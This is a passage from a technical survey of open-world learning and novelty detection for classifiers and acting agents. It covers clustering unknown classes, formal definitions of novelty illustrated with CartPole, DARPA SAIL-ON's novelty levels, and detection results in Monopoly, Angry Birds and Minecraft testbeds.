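In the fox example, the buffer holds 60 foxes and 20 cats and dogs. Suppose clustering puts 45 of the foxes and 9 of the dogs into one group. If the group passes the quality test, the system learns a class from fewer than half of the foxes that arrived, and one in six of the images in that class is a dog. Later foxes near those dogs may strengthen the mistake, and the system has no teacher to correct it.

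The quality test can catch only some errors of this kind. Birds and flowers, for example, may end up in one cluster because some pictures contain both. Once the system has learned two classes as one, it can't separate them. Splitting one class into several is also harmful, because none of the pieces covers the whole class.

### What managing the unknowns added

Six of the seven baselines keep a separate linear classifier for the original classes and differ in how they learn the discovered ones. Five of these adapt existing methods: nearest class mean, Nearest Non-Outlier, a Gaussian model, a method that stores several centres per class, and a linear classifier that rescales its weights as classes arrive. The sixth uses an Extreme Value Machine for the discovered classes. The seventh uses a single Extreme Value Machine for both the original and the discovered classes.

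Jafarzadeh and colleagues treated all 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2012 edition as known and drew the unknown ones from 166 classes that appear only in the 2010 edition. Each test had 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown images, arriving in batches of 100. The unknown images came from 5, 10, 25 or 50 classes.

A learner without labels can't match its class number 1,003 to the name "fox", so ordinary accuracy doesn't work here. Instead, the score counts correct labels for known images and adds a measure of how well the learner's groups of unknown images match the true classes. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 images the learner accepts 400 known images and labels 75% of them correctly. It also flags 300 unknown images, and its groups match the true classes with a score of 0.6. The overall score is (400 × 0.75 + 300 × 0.6) / 1,000, or 0.48. The other 300 images add nothing because the learner mistook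 known images for unknown ones or the reverse.

The next table gives median scores for the seventh learner over the last 1,000 images of each test. "No learning" means the system never adds a class. The last column, where people supply the labels, is an upper bound.

| Unknown classes | No learning | Learning without quality test | With quality test | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
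| 10 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Learning without labels clearly helps, and the quality test adds 0.02 to 0.07. But human labels still work much better, especially when there are few classes.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues also compared their seven learners with simpler versions that learn from flagged images at once instead of managing a buffer. They report that the managed learners did better with 5, 10 and 25 unknown classes. In their tables, however, the best managed learner scored higher than the best unmanaged one with 5 classes (0.594 to 0.552) and 10 (0.557 to 0.481), but lower with 25 (0.467 to 0.471) and 50 (0.442 to 0.486).

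The minimum sizes may explain the losses. When the buffer reaches 250 images, it can hold an average of 50 per class if there are 5 unknown classes, but only 5 per class if there are 50. With 50 classes, it therefore takes a long time for a class to form a cluster of 20, and in the hardest test each class had only 50 images in total. The strictness of the quality test also matters. The results in the table come from a fairly lenient version. A stricter version, which this comparison appears to have used, gave no improvement with 50 classes. Requiring good clusters means the system learns fewer mistakes, but it may also learn rare classes too late or not at all.

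Some of the apparent errors are debatable. One learner formed one class for tree trunks and another for tree tops, which lowered its score because ImageNet sorts trees by genus and species. Both classes make visual sense, and the system had no basis for grouping by species because no one had specified what the classes were for.

### Discovering classes and keeping the old ones

Novel class discovery addresses the grouping step alone. The system gets labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images that are all assumed to come from new classes, and must sort the unlabelled images into those classes. The labelled images, which ordinary clustering does not use, can help the system learn which differences matter. If the known classes are species of bird, for example, the system may learn to group by plumage and ignore the background.

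Discovery methods assume that every image belongs to a new class, which is rarely true outside a test. In the fox example, a discovery method would also assign the 20 cats and dogs in the buffer to new classes. Speed is another obstacle. Jafarzadeh and colleagues considered AutoNovel the best discovery method available but used FINCH because AutoNovel was too slow to run repeatedly on a stream.

Once a system has found a new class, it has to learn it without forgetting the old ones. The safest way is to retrain on everything, as ALOE does in each round, starting again from CLIP and training on all the labels collected so far. This takes a lot of computation and requires keeping the old images. Freezing the features and updating only the final classifier, as Nearest Non-Outlier and the learners without labels do, takes less computation.

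Freezing the features reduces forgetting, but adding a class can still cause errors on the old ones. In the example with a single feature, the threshold at 1.645 flagged 5% of the known animals. After a nearest-class-mean classifier learns the correct fox average, its boundary lies at 0.95, and it labels 17% of the known animals as foxes even though its averages for the old classes haven't changed.

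Frozen features also limit what the system can learn. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Even a thousand correctly labelled dogs wouldn't help such a system much unless it also changed its features, and changing them risks making it worse at recognising the old classes. Koch and colleagues call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. Jafarzadeh and colleagues' experiments did not cover updating the features.

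### Objects that training treats as background

An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. Its training pictures usually have boxes only for the known classes, and training treats everything else as background. If a fox appears behind a dog without a box of its own, the detector learns to ignore foxes. A classifier given a picture of a fox at least produces a score, but a detector may never draw a box around the fox, which leaves nothing to score, flag or put in a buffer.

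The same problem can return when developers add a class. Suppose they collect new pictures and draw boxes around only the foxes. Any dogs in those pictures count as background, so training on the pictures also teaches the detector to overlook dogs.

*Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) credits Joseph and colleagues with coining the term "open-world object detection" in 2021. Joseph and colleagues' system uses energy scores to flag unknown objects and trains the features of each class to cluster together. To limit forgetting, it keeps a balanced set of old examples and trains on them again after learning a new class. Jafarzadeh and colleagues found its results promising but doubted that the clustering would scale. Koch and colleagues say that retraining a deep network is typically too demanding for the small computers built into devices.

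Finding objects of any class has also become a goal in itself. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan group this work with older research on separating foreground from background and on saliency, the task of picking out the parts of an image that attract attention. These methods can find a fox without having learned the class, which helps with the background problem. But the two researchers note that separating an object from its surroundings doesn't tell a system what the object is. They expect the detection tasks to merge as models that combine images and language take over more of them. Such a model could find and name the fox if it already had suitable features for foxes. For an object it can't recognize, someone would still need to collect examples and train the model on them.

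## What counts as novel for an agent that acts

An acting agent is a system whose actions change what it observes next. A self-driving car that steers wrongly gets a different view of the road a second later, whereas a classifier's mistake, such as labeling a fox as a dog, doesn't affect the next picture it receives. For an acting agent, a situation can be new even if everything in it looks familiar.

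Dietterich lists flat tyres and loss of power steering among the novelties of an open world, alongside new diseases and new objects. Suppose a self-driving car steers straight ahead while a front tyre loses air, and the car drifts 20 centimetres to the right over the next second. The camera shows a road, lane markings and a position slightly right of centre, all of which appear in thousands of training pictures, so a detector of unknown classes would flag nothing. The novelty is that steering straight ahead led to a drift, which the car can detect only by considering the action together with the observations before and after it.

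| | Image classifier | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | a single input | a sequence of observations and actions |
| What can be new | a class | a class, or the dynamics, rules, goals or other agents |
| Where its data come from | a source its answers don't affect | partly its own actions |
| What it does about novelty | answers "unknown" | continues, probes, adapts or stops |

An agent's actions can hide a novelty. For example, a car that never brakes hard won't detect that its brakes have weakened. Actions can also produce a false novelty. A car that oversteers may end up facing the verge, a view missing from its training data, even though neither the car nor the road has changed. An agent can also act deliberately to gather evidence, for example by braking gently to test the brakes.

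An open set classifier can stop at labeling an input "unknown", but an agent must also decide how to act. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) require an agent to detect a novelty, characterize it and then accommodate it. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, pair each characterization with a response. For instance, if a new object is moving, a self-driving car may wait for it to leave the road. If the car can't characterize the object, it slows down by default. It could also ask a passenger about an unfamiliar black patch ahead, learn that it is tar, and remember the answer.

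### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives formal definitions of novelty for agents that act. It separates the state of the world, the information that reaches the agent, and the agent's interpretation of it.

The world state $w_t$ is a list of numbers describing whatever matters at time $t$, including things no sensor measures. A perceptual operator $\mathcal P$ turns it into an observation, $x_t=\mathcal P(w_t)$. This operator covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The agent uses the observation and its internal state to choose an action $a_t$. A transition function $T$ then gives the next world state, $w_{t+1}=T(w_t,a_t)$. A classifier also fits this scheme, and its action is the label it reports.

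Whether a state is novel depends on the agent's experience, meaning the world states it has been through. The agent may have forgotten or never perceived much of this experience, so its memory is an incomplete record. Only an "oracle", an observer with full knowledge of the world, has the complete record.

A dissimilarity function $D_w$ measures how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task. A state $\check w$ is a world novelty if even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from it by more than a threshold $\delta_w$:

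$$\min_{w\in E_{t-1}} D_w(w,\check w)>\delta_w .$$

Observation novelty is defined the same way, but its function $D_o$ compares only what the agent observes, and it has its own threshold $\delta_o$. Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself classifies an observation as novel or can't match it to any of its internal states.

Suppose an agent has pushed a cart with forces of 9, 10 and 11, dissimilarity is the difference in force, and the threshold is 2. A force of 12 is not novel, because it is 1 away from the nearest experience, but a force of 14 is novel, because it is 3 away. $E_{t-1}$ is the experience up to the previous step. The preprint uses $E_t$, which includes the state under test, so every state would match itself and nothing could be novel. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the conference version, corrects this.

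Even with the correction, a force of 14 stops being novel after one step because it is then part of the agent's experience, whether or not the agent noticed it. The conference version also describes a comparison with experience of non-novel worlds, which would avoid this problem.

The last part of the framework is regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action $a_t^*$:

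$$R(x_t,a_t)=\ell(x_t,a_t)-\ell(x_t,a_t^*).$$

World regret requires full knowledge of the world, while observation regret uses the best action an agent could choose from its observations. An agent can only estimate its regret, and the estimate may be wrong. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, and the car concludes that there was no problem because it kept the required two metres' distance.

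### The kinds of novelty

The main kinds of novelty come from combining these definitions.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | new in the world, in the observations and to the agent | a flat tyre makes the car drift, and the car flags it |
| Ignored | new in the world or the observations, but not to the agent | the car drifts in the same way but flags nothing |
| Imperceptible | new in the world but not in the observations | the spare tyre in the boot loses air |
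| Faux | not new in the world, but new in the observations or to the agent | a transmission glitch distorts the image of a familiar street |
| Managed | new in the world, with little or no regret | a new model of car appears ahead, and the usual following distance works |
| Nuisance | world regret and observation regret differ greatly | a hidden pendulum hits a pole that the agent is balancing |

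These kinds can overlap. A flat tyre that the car flags and handles well, for example, is both unanimous and managed.

The earlier classifier of cats and dogs flagged 60 of 100 foxes as novel, along with 20 cats and dogs. In these terms, the 60 foxes were unanimous novelties, the 40 it missed were ignored, and the 20 false alarms were faux. The photographs showed the missed foxes clearly, so they were not imperceptible. But if a separate network had first turned the photographs into features, and Boult and colleagues' definition counted that network as part of the perceptual operator, a fox with the same features as a dog would be imperceptible. Whether a novelty is imperceptible therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

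Similarly, a glitch caused by a sensor fault might count as a world novelty in the conference version, because that version stores the sensors' settings in the world state.

False alarms of this kind can stop an agent from working. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes moving the controller of an underwater vehicle from a simulator to the sea. In the simulator, the sensor readings changed only when the vehicle's situation did, but at sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same situation. A controller built for the simulator would keep reporting discrepancies and could get stuck replanning while the vehicle drifted off course. The developers fixed this by simplifying the sensor data before the planner used them.

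In the pendulum example, someone who could see the pendulum would have moved the cart out of its way, so world regret is high. An agent that couldn't see it may still have made the best choice it could, in which case its observation regret is zero. Boult and colleagues advise testers to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in scoring. Otherwise, a low score may reflect the agent's sensors rather than its decisions.

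### A pole on a cart

Boult and colleagues illustrate their definitions with CartPole, a standard small control problem. A cart carries a hinged pole, and every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The world state also includes gravity (normally 9.8), the pole's length (1), the push force (10) and any steady sideways force on the cart (normally 0), but these are hidden from the agent. If the push force changes, each set of four numbers can still look familiar, and only the way one set leads to the next is new.

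A plain distance between the two lists of world numbers wouldn't measure this well. It would depend on the units for gravity, treat harmless and harmful changes alike, and count a different starting position as a new world. Boult and colleagues instead compare predictions:

$$D_o(w,\check w)=\mathbb E\,\big\|g(w)-g(\check w)\big\|^2,\qquad g(v)=\mathcal P\big(T(M(v,\check x_t),\,a_t^*)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the world the agent expects, $\check w$ is the world it is in, and $\check x_t$ is an observation from $\check w$. The function $M$ puts the four observed numbers into a world without changing its hidden ones, so both worlds start from the same observation. Each world then moves one step under the action $a_t^*$ that is best for $w$, and $g$ is the resulting observation. The formula averages the squared difference between the two results over time and starting positions, which gives the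 average squared prediction error of an agent that still assumes $w$.

For example, when a cart is at rest with its pole upright, one push with the usual force of 10 changes the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. With a force of 15, the changes are about 0.29 and 0.44, and their squared differences from the usual changes add up to about 0.03. With a force of 20, the sum is about 0.12, so doubling the gap in force makes the dissimilarity four times as large.

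Because both worlds start from the same observation, an unusual position that the agent's own actions led to doesn't count as novelty. However, the measure adds velocities to angles, so it depends somewhat on their units.

Boult and colleagues found that the dissimilarity, averaged over 20 starting states, rose as the push force moved away from the value the agent assumed. Yet the performance of a near-optimal agent that kept its old model of the world hardly changed over a wide range of push forces. It failed only at extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to knock the pole past its limit at once. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length also did little harm. Short of those extremes, a changed push force is therefore a detectable novelty with no regret, which the framework calls a managed novelty.

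The agent's decision rule explains this result. The agent simulates both pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. Let $c$ be the pole's predicted error after one step with no push, and suppose a push of force $F$ changes it by $kF$ in either direction. The agent then compares $c+kF$ with $c-kF$. If $c$ is positive, $c-kF$ is closer to zero whatever the value of $F$, so the agent chooses the same push even when a wrong value for $F$ makes its predictions inaccurate.

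A steady sideways force is different because it shifts both outcomes in the same direction. Suppose the agent predicts an error of 0.02 without a push, but the force shifts it by −0.03. The true error would be −0.01, so the agent pushes the wrong way. In the experiments, performance dropped further as the gap between the real and assumed force grew.

If the sideways force is stronger than the push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. Regret is then close to zero again, because no action is much better than any other. Low regret can therefore mean that a novelty is harmless or that nothing can be done about it, and the definition of managed novelty doesn't distinguish between these cases.

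An agent could catch the change in push force by monitoring its predictions, but would miss it if it monitored only its score. Stopping the cart for this change would be a mistake, but an alarm could still be useful if the weaker push came from a failing motor.

### Eight levels of novelty

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on open-world novelty called SAIL-ON. A working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight levels, according to which part of the world changes. The table lists the levels with examples from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which uses a research version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

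| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | things that don't act by choice | a pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | things that act by choice | a fan appears and blows objects sideways |
| Actions | the behaviour of other agents | a familiar updraught pushes harder |
| Relations | fixed relationships between things | the slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
| Interactions | how things affect one another | round wooden blocks repel each other and attract other objects |
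| Environments | conditions that affect everything | gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | the aims of other agents | the updraught now pushes objects down |
| Events | series of changes that no agent directly chose | a storm starts after the first bird dies |

Doctor and colleagues describe the sixth level, "rules", as constraints on everything in the world. Open set recognition mostly covers new classes of objects and agents, which are only part of the first two levels.

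The levels describe how a designer made a change, which may not be clear to the agent. In this game, the updraught counts as an agent, so pushing harder is a new action and pushing down is a new goal, but the player observes only a different force in both cases. The level also doesn't determine how hard a novelty is to handle, and SAIL-ON's teams added separate ratings of easy, medium and hard. For example, a change in gravity barely affects the CartPole agent, but reversing gravity in Angry Birds changes nearly every shot.

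Gamage and colleagues designed their tasks so that a player can't avoid the novelty and has to find a different solution. A change that leaves the old solution working, like the one in push force, would not qualify.

### Langley's transformations and the closed-world objection

The SAIL-ON levels resemble a broader account in Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019), which treats novelty as a transformation of the environment. His example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, strong currents drag it off course, and chemicals near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries.

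Langley describes an environment by its layout in space and time, the things in it, the processes that change them, and the constraints they obey. Each of these can change:

- In a spatio-temporal transformation, a current might reverse or the water become more viscous in some places.
- A structural transformation might add a species or give objects a new attribute.
- A process transformation might introduce hailstorms or change how fast a vehicle turns.
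- A constraint transformation might change the temperature at which a reaction starts, or the rules of a race.

The agent must use limited experience of the new conditions to work out when the environment changed and how to revise its knowledge. Langley proposes four separate components to carry out the mission, compare observations with expectations, diagnose the cause of any mismatch, and repair the faulty knowledge. If the vehicle keeps veering right, the cause might be a cross-current or a bent propeller, and each would require a different change to the agent's knowledge.

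Boult and colleagues object that any theory that generates novelties this way must be incomplete, because a set of defined worlds and "any enumerable set of transformations between them" is itself a closed world. Their own framework only tests whether a given change is novel, so it doesn't need a method for producing changes.

The objection has some merit. A tester can create any number of new worlds by varying CartPole's gravity, masses and forces, but none will have a wall across the track. An agent that had mastered every combination could still crash into a wall. Dietterich distinguishes the known universe, which the designer knows about, from the much larger possible universe. A list of transformations that people write will mostly draw on the known universe.

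However, such a list makes the world closed only for an agent whose training covered it. In tests of open set recognition, the tester knows which classes are missing from training, but the classifier doesn't have that information and must still treat those classes as unknown. The list can also be very long. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues defined 24 ways to alter the formal description of a planning problem. They estimate that a single alteration can turn one data-network problem into at least 1,570,323 different environments, though their experiment used only 136 changes.

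Boult and colleagues also have to specify a space of allowed world states and a dissimilarity function, and their theory couldn't represent a wall that this space left out. Their approach has the advantage that an observer can add the wall to the description after it appears and then judge whether it was novel, whereas a generator can't produce a change that its language can't describe.

In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) argues that open-world learning can have some constraints. An agent that has to adapt after a few observations needs some assumptions about what kinds of change are likely.

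The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from a test, but it isn't a good reason to reject Langley's account. If an agent adapts to a thousand generated changes, that is evidence that it can adapt to others of the same general kind, and weaker evidence that it can adapt to changes the generator can't express. Testers also need a way to produce novelties, and a definition that only helps them recognize novelties doesn't provide one.

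Dannenhauer and colleagues keep only transformations that an agent can learn from. A change must affect the performance of at least one policy, or rule for choosing actions (relevance), alter what the agent observes (noticeability), and allow some policy to outperform the one that was best before the change (controllability). The next table applies these conditions to CartPole.

| Change | Relevant | Noticeable | Controllable |
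|---|---|---|---|
| moderately different push force | yes | yes | no |
| sideways force weaker than the push | yes | yes | yes |
| sideways force stronger than the push | yes | yes | barely, if at all |
| changes to a second cart that the agent can't observe and that affects nothing | no | no | no |

The push force counts as relevant because a poor policy, such as always pushing left, would fail at a different time. But the old best policy still works, so the agent gains nothing by learning. Only the weaker sideways force clearly meets all three conditions. This filter makes sense for testing adaptation, though it excludes some changes that an agent should detect, including disasters it can't prevent but could report.

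### Novel to whom, and in what context

Dannenhauer and colleagues also define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has experienced. They argue that if novelty depended on experience, testers could compare two agents on the same novelty only if both had the same history. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *AI Autonomy*, that what is novel to one agent may not be novel to another.

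Suppose one CartPole agent has trained with sideways forces from −3 to 3 and another only with a force of 0. A tester then applies a force of 2 to both. If both keep the pole up, only the second has shown that it can cope with something new, because the first agent's training covered this case. Defining novelty by the environment ensures that both agents face the same test, but interpreting the result requires knowing how each was trained.

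Liu and colleagues distinguish absolute novelty, which the agent has never encountered, from contextual novelty, in which a familiar thing appears in a familiar setting where it is very unlikely. Their example is a deer in a crowded city street. A self-driving car may know both deer and city streets, so its image classifier could label everything correctly, but the car would still have good reason to slow down. The probability of $x$ in context $Q$, written $P(x\mid Q)$, is very low. Here $x$ has to be a general category such as "deer", because the exact arrangement of vehicles on any street is also extremely improbable.

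The 2021 paper on self-initiated learning, which shares four authors with *AI Autonomy*, called such cases surprising but not novel, as long as the agent had seen the thing before. For an agent that acts, the change of name matters less than how the agent responds. An agent that responds only to absolute novelty would ignore the deer, and it could also miss the flat tyre if it checked each image separately.

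The opposite mistake is to react to everything new. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. It should ask an unfamiliar person with luggage for a name and learn the face, but do nothing if the person has no luggage and so is probably not a guest. A self-driving car should likewise ignore new objects in shop windows and concentrate on those that are on the road or might move onto it. These choices require a good deal of prior knowledge about hotels and roads, and they can still be wrong, for example when a guest's luggage is arriving separately.

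## How well acting agents detect novelty

Deciding which novelties matter is useful only if the agent notices them. Many detectors rely on a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent acts, compares the prediction with its sensor readings, and treats the difference as surprise. In the flat-tyre example, the model predicts that the car will stay in the middle of its lane, so the prediction error is large when the car drifts.

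### Adding up the surprise

One large error proves little, because gusts of wind and noisy sensors cause errors in an unchanged world too. The cumulative sum (cusum) algorithm, which dates from 1954, therefore adds up errors over time. If $e_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, the running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-\Delta),$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The constant $\Delta$, called the drift, is the amount of error the detector forgives at each step. Under ordinary conditions the total keeps falling back to zero, but after a lasting change it climbs.

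Suppose $\Delta$ is 1.5 and the world changes just before step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at step 12, the sixth step of the new conditions. With a threshold of 2.2, it comes at the third step. A threshold of 1.8 would detect the change at the second step, but it also causes a false alarm at step 4.

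The drift $\Delta$ matters just as much. If $\Delta$ were 3, the total would stay at zero and no threshold would detect the change. If $\Delta$ were 1, the total would reach 3 before the change. Whoever sets these constants has to guess how large the errors from an unforeseen change will be.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses a simpler method. Its agent describes the world with symbolic rules and reports a novelty when one rule fails $n$ times in a row. After trying several values, the developers chose $n=2$ as a compromise between false alarms and missed novelties.

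Suppose a rule fails by chance 5% of the time in the old world and 50% of the time in the new one. In the old world, the chance that two consecutive uses both fail is 1 in 400, and the chance that three all fail is 1 in 8,000. In the new world, the agent needs an average of 6 uses to get two failures in a row, and 14 to get three. Missing a novelty is a serious problem for this agent because it stops learning once it has mastered the original task and starts again only after an alarm.

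### The SAIL-ON trials

Most of the evidence on whole agents comes from SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that produced the eight levels of novelty. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme as aiming to build systems that act appropriately and effectively in novel situations, partly with military uses in mind. One group of teams made the novelties and another built the agents, so developers couldn't tailor an agent to the test.

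Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how agents were tested on detecting novelty in Monopoly. They built a simulator that can alter the game. They gave teams some example alterations but kept the ones for the formal evaluations secret. In each trial, an agent plays a sequence of games, and the first few follow the ordinary rules. The simulator then introduces a change, at a point the agent's developers don't know, and keeps it until the trial ends. The agent sends a signal when it is confident that something has changed. It is not allowed to go offline to retrain.

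An agent playing Monopoly can notice a third die on the first roll, but it still has to work out how the die changes the game. Players become less likely to land on neighbouring properties of the same colour in successive turns, so owning a colour group earns less, while owning all four railroads still pays well. Other changes, such as a biased die, are hard to notice. A die that shows a six a quarter of the time averages 45 sixes in 180 rolls, while a fair die averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5, so the agent may need well over a hundred rolls to be reasonably sure that the die is biased.

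The programme used three main kinds of measure:

- A correctly detected trial is one in which the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The score is the share of all trials that meet this condition.
- Detection delay is the number of games or tasks from the change to the alarm, counting the one in which the alarm comes. The best possible value is 1.
- Performance after the change is the share of games won or tasks passed. Testers may average it over the whole period after the change, which rewards fast adaptation, or over only the last part, which shows how well the agent plays once it has had time to adapt.

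Suppose an agent plays ten trials. It raises a false alarm in two, never raises an alarm in three, and detects the change in the other five after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 games. Its detection score is 50% and its average delay is 2 games. The average leaves out the trials the agent got wrong, so an agent that detects only obvious changes can have a short average delay.

Random guessing also earns a detection score well above zero. In a trial of 100 games where the change is equally likely to begin in any game, an alarm that goes off at random in 2% of games would score about 30%.

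### Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) reports how its agent performed in an independent evaluation that DARPA funded separately. Each trial had 100 games against three baseline opponents, and one novelty appeared during one of those games. The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from rents, dice probabilities and other board features. It reads some of these features from the game every turn, infers others from the results of its actions, and updates its estimates when they change.

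The evaluators sorted novelties into three categories and rated each as easy, medium or hard. Class novelties (CN) add new kinds of object or action. Attribute novelties (AN) change a property of something familiar, such as a rent. Representation novelties (RN) rearrange the board or the colour groups. Each of the two columns for rivals gives the best result from any other team, and the two results may come from different teams.

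| Novelty | Detected | Games won | Best rival, detected | Best rival, games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
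| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

How well an agent detected novelties was largely unrelated to how well it coped with them. With hard representation novelties, the agent detected the change in only 32% of trials, close to chance, yet it won 82% of its games, more than in the ordinary game. With hard class novelties, it detected 48% and won 29%. One rival won 43% of games in that category but detected no more than 24% of the novelties. Across all nine categories, the correlation between the agent's detection rate and its win rate is only about 0.17.

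The agent's design probably explains much of this. An agent that calculates its chances from the current layout will play a rearranged board sensibly without ever reporting a novelty. The same agent may detect a new kind of object but have no term for it in its calculations.

The win rates also depend on the opponents, which Kejriwal and Thomas say followed fixed strategies in their simulator. A change that hurt every player could therefore raise the agent's win rate if it hurt the opponents more, which may explain why the agent won 94% of games with medium attribute novelties. The study did not measure detection delay, so an alarm in the last game counted as much as one right after the change.

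### Physics puzzles

Both people and agents have been tested on NovPhy, the test based on Angry Birds. Gamage and colleagues combined eight novelties, one for each SAIL-ON level, with five physical scenarios such as rolling and falling, which gave 40 combinations. The 47 human players had little or no experience of the game. They played ten trials each, and every trial had one to four ordinary tasks followed by four novel ones. The agents played 40 trials of each combination, each with 1 to 40 ordinary tasks followed by 40 novel ones.

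The table averages the agents' results over the eight novelties. The last row shows calculated results for an alarm that goes off at random in 3% of tasks, assuming that the number of ordinary tasks is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40.

| Player | Correctly detected trials | Average delay, in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 1.07 |
| Datalab | 45% | 8 |
| Eagle's Wing | 45% | 10 |
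| Pig Shooter | 15% | 5 |
| Agent that shoots at random | 28% | 15 |
| Random alarm | 40% | 17 |

People had at most four chances per trial to raise a false alarm, while the agents had up to 40. But a random alarm in the human trials could score only about 35%, so people did far better than chance. The best agents barely beat chance, though Datalab and Eagle's Wing detected changes sooner than a random alarm would.

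All these agents monitored their own pass rate instead of their predictions. Gamage and colleagues considered detection trivial because they had designed the tasks so that the old solution stopped working. But an agent can only detect this if its solution worked before. Pig Shooter always shoots straight at a pig, which usually gives the same result before and after the change, so it had little change to detect.

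The seven learning agents have no detection scores because the testers told them when the novelty arrived. Even so, they passed only 0% or 1% of their last 20 tasks when gravity was reversed or the slingshot was on the other side of the screen, while people passed 92% and 97% of their last two tasks. The two best learning agents relied on a shot-planning tool built for the ordinary game and couldn't change it. These two agents did better when wooden objects became magnetic, passing 72% and 75% of tasks while people passed 69%, though the agents had many more tasks to practise on.

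Human players sometimes coped with a novelty without noticing it. When an updraught became stronger in the simplest scenario, they only had to adjust their aim slightly, and those who missed the change did about as well as those who detected it. In a few other combinations of scenario and novelty, players who took longer to detect the change also tended to adapt less well.

### Images and game states

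In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on recordings from a modified version of Minecraft, a game set in a world of blocks. In the recordings, an agent developed by Muhammad and colleagues gathers materials and builds a pogo stick, which takes about 60 actions. Each step has an image and a text description of the game state, including the position of every object.

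The state detector uses the size of its prediction error as the novelty score. It is a small network, trained only on ordinary episodes, that predicts 26 variables of the game state from the previous two or five steps. The image detector compresses and reconstructs each patch of an image, then measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. A combined detector adds the two scores. For all three, an episode's score is the highest score of any step in it.

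The test used novelties that changed gameplay: fences around trees, trees that yield more wood, and characters who help or rob the player. Feeney and colleagues hid unfamiliar object names from the state detector, which could otherwise have detected a fence by finding the word "fence".

The table shows results at a lenient threshold, which catches 95% of novel episodes, and a strict one, at which 95% of flagged episodes are novel. False alarms are the share of ordinary episodes flagged, and delays are in steps. The state and combined rows use five previous steps.

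| Detector | AUROC | Lenient: false alarms | Lenient: delay | Strict: novel episodes caught | Strict: false alarms | Strict: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.82 | 69% | 5 | 66% | 19% | 14 |
| Game state | 0.82 | 88% | 10 | 5% | 1% | 33 |
| Combined | 0.85 | 66% | 7 | 75% | 22% | 13 |

The image and state detectors have the same AUROC, but with the strict threshold, the image detector catches two-thirds of novel episodes and the state detector almost none. Most episodes last about 50 steps, so a 13-step delay takes up about a quarter of the time the agent could have used to adapt.

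The strict threshold also looks better than it would in practice. The figures imply that about 85% of the test episodes were novel. If only 1% were novel, the combined detector would still catch 75% of the novel episodes and flag 22% of the ordinary ones, but only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

Detecting new objects in single images was harder still. The best detector, which uses Mahalanobis distances, had an AUROC of 0.75. At a threshold where 80% of flagged images were novel, every detector caught less than 3% of the novel images. The objects are often small or partly hidden, unlike the large, centred objects in most tests of image classifiers.

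### World models without a hand-set threshold

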